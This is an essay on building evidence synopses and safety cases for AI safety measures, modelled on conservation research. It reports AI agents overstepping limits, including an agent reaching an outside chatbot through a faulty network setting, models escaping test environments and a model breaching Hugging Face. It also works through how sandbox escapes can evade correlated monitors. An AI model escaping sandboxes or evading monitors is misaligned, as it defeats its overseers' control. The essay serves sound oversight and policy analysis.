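The database now covers 4,120 actions and summarises 9,550 studies, according to a 2026 Conservation Evidence news update. By October 2024 the team had scanned over 1.6 million papers in more than 650 journals, half of them in languages other than English, according to the University of Cambridge's *A man with a big idea*.

On its fundraising page, the University of Cambridge's Conservation Evidence team asks donors for £2,000 to review one action, or £80,000 to cover a whole subject with little evidence, such as seagrass. The team's core budget is about £500,000 a year, and individual subjects cost extra, according to its *Funders for Effective Conservation*.

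Staff search the broad conservation journals every year, but they aim to update each synopsis only every few years. In 2026 they were still working on what they called a "much-needed" update on bees.

### Whether they improve conservation

Nobody has measured how much the synopses help wildlife. When Sutherland and colleagues described the database, the only direct evidence of its effect on decisions was the Walsh experiment, which measured what managers said they would do. The project was looking for funding to study results in practice.

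Nigel Taylor and colleagues wrote a paper marking 20 years of evidence-based conservation. According to Conservation Evidence, they highlight cases in which using evidence clearly made conservation more effective or better value for money. They also caution that using evidence doesn't always improve outcomes, especially when people do it badly, and that how much to invest in it depends on the decision. Taylor works on the Conservation Evidence database, so this caution is more persuasive than the favourable cases. Selected cases also can't show how often the approach succeeds.

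The main economic argument for sharing synopses is that it spreads the cost of a review across many managers. Looking up evidence achieves nothing if a manager would have chosen the best measure anyway. Suppose a review costs £2,000 and has a 10% chance of changing the choice of each manager who reads it. If only one manager reads it, a changed choice has to be worth £20,000 to cover the cost. If 100 managers read it, about ten will change their choice, and each change needs to be worth only £200.

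More optimistic figures are weak. Conservation Evidence tells potential funders that practitioners, in surveys of over 30 of them, consistently believed good summaries would let them achieve the same results for at least 30% less money, but they were guessing at the value of summaries they didn't have.

Relatively few organisations seem to have adopted the approach. *Conservation is becoming more evidence-based* (Christie, 2026) describes a search of about 162,000 conservation and environmental job adverts from 2002 to 2025. Mentions of using evidence rose over the period but still appeared in only a small share of recent adverts. Adverts show what employers want applicants to think they value, so the search can't show how many employers changed their decisions.

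### What AI safety has so far

AI safety has begun the first step, listing the measures. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) lists 831 measures from 13 documents, including government guidance, expert surveys and a Californian bill, and sorts nearly all of them into 23 groups. The largest groups are testing and auditing (127 measures) and risk management (125). Only 101 of the 831 are technical or security measures, and nine of those concern model alignment.

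The catalogue shows what people have proposed. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether the measures work, what they cost or how they affect one another. Many of the measures have no stated risk, so anyone turning the catalogue into a synopsis would have to supply one, because a measure can be effective only against a particular harm. They would also have to define terms such as "red teaming", which the 13 documents use for different activities.

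The team plans a larger review. An earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), describes a review that would cover more frameworks that propose measures. This would make the list more complete, but someone would still have to find and summarise the tests of those measures.

The second *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to a synopsis, since it gives short verdicts on the main technical measures. But it surveys the whole field, including what AI can do and what could go wrong, and doesn't score each measure. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also synthesises research, but does so to set priorities for future work.

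At £2,000 each, reviewing all 831 measures would cost about £1.7 million, and reviewing only the 101 technical and security measures would cost about £200,000. The true cost would probably be higher, because AI specialists are expensive and Conservation Evidence can reuse two decades of searches. Even at five times the price, reviewing the technical and security measures would cost about £1 million. Ideally, the money would come from someone other than the companies whose measures the panel would score.

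### A sample entry

The table below sketches an entry for one measure, removing hazardous material from a model's training data. The findings come from reviews by Bengio and colleagues and by Ziosi and colleagues.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Measure | Remove documents on a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, before training |
| Claim | The model can't give expert help on the subject, even if someone retrains it |
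| Model tested | Name, size, training date and share of data removed, from the original study |
| Comparison | Defences that developers add after training |
| Result | Ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining |
| Limits | Seems to work for complex subjects such as science, but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language |
| Known way round it | A user can put the missing knowledge in the prompt |
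| Certainty | Provisionally low, until a panel has scored the original studies |
| Side effects | The model may lose useful abilities too |
| Expiry | One year after the last search, or sooner if someone finds a cheap way to restore the knowledge |

Writing the entry raises questions that are easy to miss in a one-line verdict. For example, "ten times more effective" might mean that attackers needed ten times as much retraining, or that they succeeded a tenth as often. The entry should specify which, because a well-funded attacker may be able to afford ten times as much retraining.

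Comparing data removal with other defences helps a company choose between them, but a company deciding whether to remove the data at all needs a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on everything. Researchers can't switch data removal off as they can a filter, so they have to train a second model. This is expensive, so they are likely to use small models, and the panel would have to judge whether the result applies to much larger ones.

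The expiry date should depend partly on how people use models. A model that never learned a subject may be able to look it up if it can search the web, so a result from a model without search tools may not hold for a model that has them.

### What would have to differ from conservation

Every summary of an AI study would need tags giving the exact model, the safeguard version and the test dates. Without them, a summary could combine the 3,000 hours of attacks on Anthropic's prototype classifiers with the later version's low refusal rate, and describe a safeguard that never existed. Tags would also let editors mark a result as out of date when the company replaces the safeguard.

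The summary should describe the attack as carefully as a conservation summary describes the habitat. Readers need to know who the attackers were, how long they had, what access they had and whether they could adapt after a failure. The panel could then score the intervention separately against careless users, casual misusers and skilled attackers. A single average would make a filter that stops only careless users look moderately good against everyone.

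Conservation Evidence leaves out practitioners' unpublished experience because it is hard to collect systematically and outsiders can't easily judge its biases. In AI safety, the same rule would exclude much of the data on real use, which companies keep to themselves. Whoever compiles an AI safety synopsis could invite companies to submit results in confidence and publish only the totals, labelled with who ran each test.

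Companies might submit only their good results, however. Suppose 20 companies each test a useless measure, and each has a 5% chance of getting a favourable result by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A useless safety measure can still test well at some companies by chance. If only those companies submit their results, the synopsis will contain only favourable studies. A public register where companies list their tests before running them would at least show how many results are missing, though companies worried about lawsuits may be reluctant to join.

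Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. A study of a filter may include the prompts that got past it, or reveal which hazardous questions the model then answered. People compiling a synopsis could report the success rate and the general type of attack, and share the prompts only with vetted researchers. Even a success rate can help attackers choose a target, so the compilers might have to wait until the company has fixed the fault before publishing it. Most readers couldn't check such a summary against the study, so at least two independent reviewers with full access should confirm it.

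Developers also use several measures at once, and two good filters may miss the same attacks. Twenty measures make 190 possible pairs, which is far too many to test, but a synopsis could include entries for the few combinations that companies commonly use.

### Tests of AI tools that retrieve evidence

AI could make a synopsis easier to use. *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines enables expert-level retrieval* (Iyer, Christie and colleagues, 2025) tested ten language models on multiple-choice questions about the Conservation Evidence database. Six members of the team that built the database answered the same 45 questions. The models answered under six conditions, including one in which they relied on memory, one in which they received the correct page, and three in which they received two pages chosen by a search system.

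*AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions*, by Grimwood and Christie, reports that the best search system combined keywords with a search by meaning. Leading models using it answered between 95.6% and 97.8% of 45 questions correctly, compared with 94.8% for the experts. The difference is about one answer, which could easily be chance. The models were much faster than the experts, who took over two minutes per question.

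Without the database, average scores fell to between 62.6% and 69.8%. The combined search found the right page 88.9% of the time, about as often as the experts, compared with 71.1% for keywords alone. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may retain more from training. But no model can retain results published after its training, which in AI safety would include many of the important ones.

The test had an easy format. A practitioner is more likely to ask an open question, such as which filter would suit a medical chatbot, and a good answer would have to weigh several studies. Iyer and colleagues present their work as a first step towards testing such answers. One of the ten models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also written the questions, which might have given it an advantage. The test measured whether the models could find what the database contains, not whether they could help managers make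 better decisions.

AI can also help compile a synopsis. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* (2025) describes a system that searches the literature, selects relevant studies and extracts their data. The system found 97% of the studies in an earlier manual review, along with many relevant ones that the review had missed. The 97% figure doesn't measure how many irrelevant papers the system included or how accurately it extracted data.

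The MIT team had a worse experience when it used AI assistants to extract measures from documents in 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the assistants sometimes missed measures, merged several into one or invented new ones, and people ended up doing the extraction. Current models are probably more reliable, and a compiler could estimate their error rate by having people check a random sample of entries. If they found no errors in 300 entries, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1%.

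The amount of checking can also depend on the decision. Evidence TAP, the project now developing the conservation system, proposes minimal human checking for urgent questions and expert checks at every stage when more is at stake (*What we're building*).

Fake, AI-generated "poison" papers also threaten this kind of work, according to a 2025 comment in *Nature* included in Evidence TAP's *Papers*. AI safety would add two problems. Papers on prompt injection contain text written to hijack any model that reads it, and a model that summarises tests of a company's safeguards might come from that company or a rival. Evidence TAP runs models on its own computers, which would make it easier to avoid commercial models but not to avoid hijacking.

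### Objections to a synopsis

Evidence synopses could be useful even if AI safety has little evidence to summarise. When Iyer and colleagues ran their test, the conservation database listed 3,890 actions, and 42% of them had no studies. Funders can use those empty entries to decide what research to pay for, and managers can see that nobody has checked whether those actions work. González-Suárez, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation evidence is biased but can support decision‐making*, conclude that even a skewed set of studies can guide decisions about common and severe threats to land vertebrates and amphibians.

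The objection is stronger for AI's rarest and most severe threats. For these, a synopsis could offer little except evidence on substitutes, and it should label that evidence as such. It should also clearly distinguish "no evidence" from "evidence of no effect", which the bird managers tended to treat alike.

A more serious difficulty is that the field moves quickly. Conservation Evidence allows one to three years to cover a subject, and a company may replace its filter several times in that period. Automating searches and starting with a few important measures would help. A synopsis would be most useful for general findings, such as whether the effects of removing training data persist after retraining. A company should rely on its own tests to assess the current version of its filter.

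Readers might also trust a synopsis more than they should. Sutherland and colleagues concede that percentage scores could give readers a false sense of precision, and are considering broad categories instead. A median can hide disagreement. A panel whose members all give a score of 50 has the same median as one whose scores are spread evenly between 10 and 90. Publishing the full range of scores would reveal the difference.

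Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than in conservation, because many of the people who know most about AI safeguards work for the companies that sell them. Panel members could at least declare their interests and abstain from scoring their own employer's measures.

Christie warns of "evidence-washing", in which organisations claim to use evidence without changing how they decide. An AI company could do this by citing a high score for filters in general to defend its own weak filter. Christie also suggests saving the most rigorous use of evidence for decisions with large costs and consequences. An AI company following this advice would examine the evidence on its weapons filters much more closely than the evidence on its chatbot's tone.

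### A trial with safety staff

A synopsis of perhaps 20 measures would be enough to test whether safety staff would act on a synopsis. Researchers could recruit people who choose or check safety measures and ask how likely they would be to use each measure on a described system. They would then randomly assign half of the participants to read the synopsis and the other half to read equally long descriptions of the same measures without any results. Everyone would then rate the measures again.

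This design would fix two weaknesses of the 2014 conservation experiment, which had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports of whether they had changed their minds.

Suppose 45% of the people who read the synopsis change their view of a given measure, compared with 25% of the others. The first figure is close to the conservation result, and the second is a guess. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

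[1.96 × √(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.75)]² / 0.20² ≈ 88

people, or about 90 with a small margin. (The 0.35 is the average of the two rates.) If the synopsis raised the rate only from 25% to 35%, each group would need about 330.

Finding 180 people could be difficult. When Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry to discuss red-teaming, three agreed. At that rate, the researchers running the trial would have to invite 960. Participants might also share the synopsis with coworkers in the other group, which would reduce the difference between the groups. Assigning whole teams to the same group would prevent most of this, but if each team had five members whose answers were slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), the trial would need 40% more people.

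The direction of the changes matters as much as the number. If staff respond to evidence, they should move towards measures with good results and away from those with poor ones. The list should therefore include at least one popular measure that has done badly in well-designed tests. Staff who accept the favourable results but find fault with the unfavourable ones would be acting like Cochrane's cardiologists.

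The researchers should also track real choices for about a year, because ratings record only what participants intend to do, and the medical trials suggest that fewer decisions than ratings would change. Companies could let the researchers see which measures each team installed, removed or retested, and the reasons it recorded at the time. There may be too few decisions for a firm statistical result, particularly if several participants contribute to the same one.

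Even so, the records could show where the process fails. If the synopsis changed neither ratings nor choices, staff may already have known the results or may not have trusted them. If it changed ratings but not choices, staff had the information they needed, but something else, such as a release date or an executive's decision, prevented them from using it, so a better synopsis wouldn't help.

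## Rules that make a decision depend on evidence

A company can ignore even a good summary of the evidence. A rule can make that harder by requiring somebody to look at the results before a training run starts, a model is released or a safeguard stays in use. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had such rules, and AI companies have begun to write their own. Under any of these rules, staff can end up filling in the documents and then doing what they had already planned.

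### What a safety case contains

The most demanding rule is that nobody may proceed without a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This rule mainly addresses people who know the results and disregard them, because they have to explain in writing why the results don't change the decision. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

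Suppose a company wants to let a new model run code inside a sandbox, with a monitor watching for escapes. It decides in advance to go ahead only if no more than one escape attempt in 1,000 would get out unnoticed. Staff then stage 2,000 attempts. With invented numbers, the case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 attempt in 1,000 gets out unnoticed |
| Evidence | The sandbox stopped 99% of the attempts, and the monitor flagged 95% |
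| Argument | The two barriers fail independently, so 1% × 5% = 0.05% of attempts beat both, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Rebuttal | Of the 20 attempts that got out, the monitor missed 5, which is 1 in 400 of all attempts |

The argument is wrong even though both percentages in the evidence are correct, because the attempts that got past the sandbox were also more likely to evade the monitor. A reviewer who saw only the percentages would have approved the plan.

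Feakins and colleagues, safety engineers and a lawyer at the University of York, complain that some published AI safety cases leave out the argument. One cites only evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. Without a written argument, readers can't spot a mistake like the one above.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

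The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn described the procedure in Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case has to cover the model's alignment training, its sandbox and the monitoring.

1. The team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team has to reply.
4. Senior leaders review the case, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
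5. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

The leaders in charge of a run also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case. The veto is a change from the Preparedness Framework, which lets the company's leadership reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

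In September OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them. By November 18, it had introduced safety cases. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that a model could move from research to use by staff, and then to the public, only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or drop the release. It is less clear whether dissent reports and individual vetoes had become routine by then.

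Even a count of vetoes would be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that the cases are all good, that teams withdraw weak cases early, or that reviewers approve everything. The number of runs that changed after a dissent report would be more informative.

OpenAI does sometimes abandon a release, as it did in September, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. That was too early for the new guidelines to have had much influence.

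Under one of the guidelines, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. In the September incident that led OpenAI to pause training, an AI agent had used a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. The automatic pause wouldn't have helped, because someone had responded so quickly.

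The slow part in this case was apparently deciding to halt the model. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false, so it fits this problem better than the newer system does, if this alert was serious enough to fall under the rule. The newer system halts a model within 35 seconds, but it only shortens the wait after someone gives the order.

### Whether staff will dissent

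A compulsory dissent report might have helped earlier in the year. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments, two employees emailed executives to warn that security was inadequate. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. Executives can ignore an email more easily than a report that the training team must answer.

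But the person writing the report still works for the company. News broke on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied wrongdoing and wrote that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

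Outsiders can't settle who is right. Either way, the firings could discourage dissent if the remaining staff can't tell which conduct led to them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help whichever account of the firings is true.

### Cases that only confirm a decision

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI companies could easily produce such cases, because most AI safety cases so far concern the moment of release. By then the company has spent the money and announced the product, and the case amounts to a report that testers found nothing wrong. That would not be enough for a jet engine, which engineers consider safe because of decisions they made throughout its design. Crash-free test flights are only one part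 of the argument.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a more basic objection. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. A team asked to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for support for that conclusion, and may come to believe its own argument.

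The engineers reply that this describes a safety case done badly. Work on a proper one starts before anyone builds the system and continues until its retirement, and most of that work is collecting evidence about risk. The work should change the design, for example by leading the company to remove weapons material from the training data or to reject an architecture that would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

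Safety cases are only partly reassuring, because even established industries sometimes write them without properly looking for dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, prepared by defence engineers in a field that had used safety cases for years. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had missed the danger because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of flying.

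The methods may also transfer poorly to advanced AI. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers normally argue that a system is safe under defined operating conditions and when used as intended. A general-purpose model has no short list of operating conditions, and some of its users are trying to misuse it. Long, a doctoral student in York's safety assurance community, concludes that it isn't clear how to apply the methods to advanced AI or whether they would work.

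A dissent report is one defence against a one-sided safety case. It resembles a "risk case", a document arguing that the system is dangerous. Some AI researchers want reviewers to read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that reading both documents leads to worse decisions.

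### Pass marks set before the test

A simpler rule is to write down, before the test, what result would count as success. This addresses the habit of finding reasons to accept any score.

In medicine, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over those years, so the rule may not explain the whole drop. The comparison also doesn't show how many doctors changed a treatment as a result.

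A company can defeat this rule by setting a standard that any filter would meet, or by changing the standard afterwards. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the framework's "critical" threshold for hacking, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rewrite may well be an improvement, since the old safeguards had just failed and the new monitoring is stricter. Outsiders can more easily judge whether it is an improvement if OpenAI keeps both versions public and assesses each model by the version in force when its tests began.

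Fixed criteria also miss failures that nobody expected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model built for long tasks, which then failed in ways the existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A company that treated its original pass mark as final would have continued without these changes. The criteria therefore need to say who can stop the work when something goes wrong that they don't cover.

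### Recorded reasons and expiry dates

A full safety case would take too long for smaller decisions. A company could instead keep a short record for each safety measure, listing the harm it should reduce, the alternatives considered, the evidence for it and the result that would have led to a different choice. If the only reason recorded for a filter is that other companies use the same one, the next reviewer will see that the company copied it without checking whether it works.

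Staff can easily write such a record after the decision, or copy it from the previous model's. An auditor could check the dates and compare the wording across several models. Identical reasons for very different models would suggest habit, though the old reason might still hold.

Each record should also have a retesting date, so that measures are still tested after adoption. If the company misses the date, the filter should stay on, because an untested filter may still be better than none. But the company could have to restrict the model to trusted customers until someone runs the test, which would give it a commercial reason to test on time.

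US drug regulation shows that a rule like this can change decisions, though slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early on limited evidence if the maker agrees to run another trial. In 2011 it approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on those terms. The second trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023. Without the required trial, doctors might still be prescribing Makena. But they could keep prescribing it for about four years after the bad result because the rule set no quick deadline for acting on it. An AI company could avoid this delay by setting a date for the decision as well as for the test.

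The example from conservation is weaker. The compulsory monitoring at Norwich began after the gantries were built, so it could improve the next road more easily than that one.

### Publishing failures without punishing them

If companies publish only the measures that worked, each may waste months on the same bad idea. A rule requiring them to also publish failed measures would address the missing evidence and make a synopsis much more trustworthy.

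OpenAI has a partial version for incidents. When a safeguard fails, the company investigates whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses the failure if it considers this possible and appropriate, according to 日本時事新聞. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The policy covers only safeguards that fail in use, so it excludes a filter that did badly in testing and never reached a product, even though another company might be about to try the same design.

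Publication can become a formality if the company reports trivial failures in detail and serious ones in a vague sentence. A standard form would help, with fields for the attack, the number of attempts, the failure rate and what the company did next.

Companies will resist publishing failures that lawyers can use against them. Legal protection for honest negative results would reduce this risk. US aviation has had a similar protection since 1976. NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules, collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

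An AI version could stop courts from using a test result as grounds for extra damages if the company registered the test in advance, published the result and fixed the fault by a deadline. Without these conditions, a company might hide embarrassing documents by running them through the scheme, much as cybersecurity lawyers have already done with legal privilege. Victims should still be free to sue over the harm itself.

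### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign the safety chapter agree to define in advance what level of risk they will accept, to use safeguards that hold up against attackers, and to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying their decision to go ahead. The report must describe the safeguards and their limitations, and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. This comes close to requiring a safety case, except that each company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

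California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, how they judge before release whether their safeguards are adequate, and how they use outsiders to assess how effective those safeguards are. They must follow the framework and may not make false or misleading statements about it. The law sets no minimum performance for a safeguard.

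Under this approach, companies choose their practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the power to verify the claims. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It also says California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. Until the state does that, a company could meet the disclosure requirement with weak tests and face little challenge.

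Both sets of rules leave gaps before release. The framework OpenAI wrote to comply with them applies to models it has deployed externally, and only in some cases to internal ones. The model that breached Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The September guidelines, which apply from the training run onward, could cover such models, but the company can change them because they are its own rules.

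Another California bill, AB 1405, would create registration, independence, transparency and accountability requirements for AI auditors, according to Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support on September 9, 2026, when the bill had passed the legislature and was headed to Governor Gavin Newsom for a decision. The bill would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly auditor, though it wouldn't by itself require any company to show that its safeguards work.

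### Who has to prove what

Rules that require evidence can also delay protection, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They note that tobacco companies held off regulation for decades by insisting that the science wasn't settled. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own products, so a rule against regulating without proof would reward them for not gathering it. The paper recommends starting with policies that produce evidence, such as duties to document, test and report.

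The same test result can lead to different decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the company in the sandbox example improves its monitor and stages another 2,000 attempts, and none gets out unnoticed. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%, still above the company's limit of 0.1%. If critics have to prove that the system is dangerous, they have no failure in this test to point to, and the company goes ahead. If the company has to prove that the system is safe, it needs about 1,000 more attempts without a failure, which in this case would add perhaps a few days of computing.

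Developers have sometimes accepted this burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added protections to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability limits, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But the proposal will mean little until it specifies the limits and how to pass the check.

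Some decisions should require more evidence than others. A company that wants to release a riskier model should have strong evidence first, because it can't undo the harm if it is wrong. A company that wants to add a cheap filter needs much less, because waiting for a good study would leave users unprotected. It can install the filter now, record that the choice is a guess, and set a date for the test. This approach suits measures that are easy to reverse. Bat gantries were expensive and hard to replace with an underpass once the road was open, so their builders had good reason to test one before putting up fifteen.
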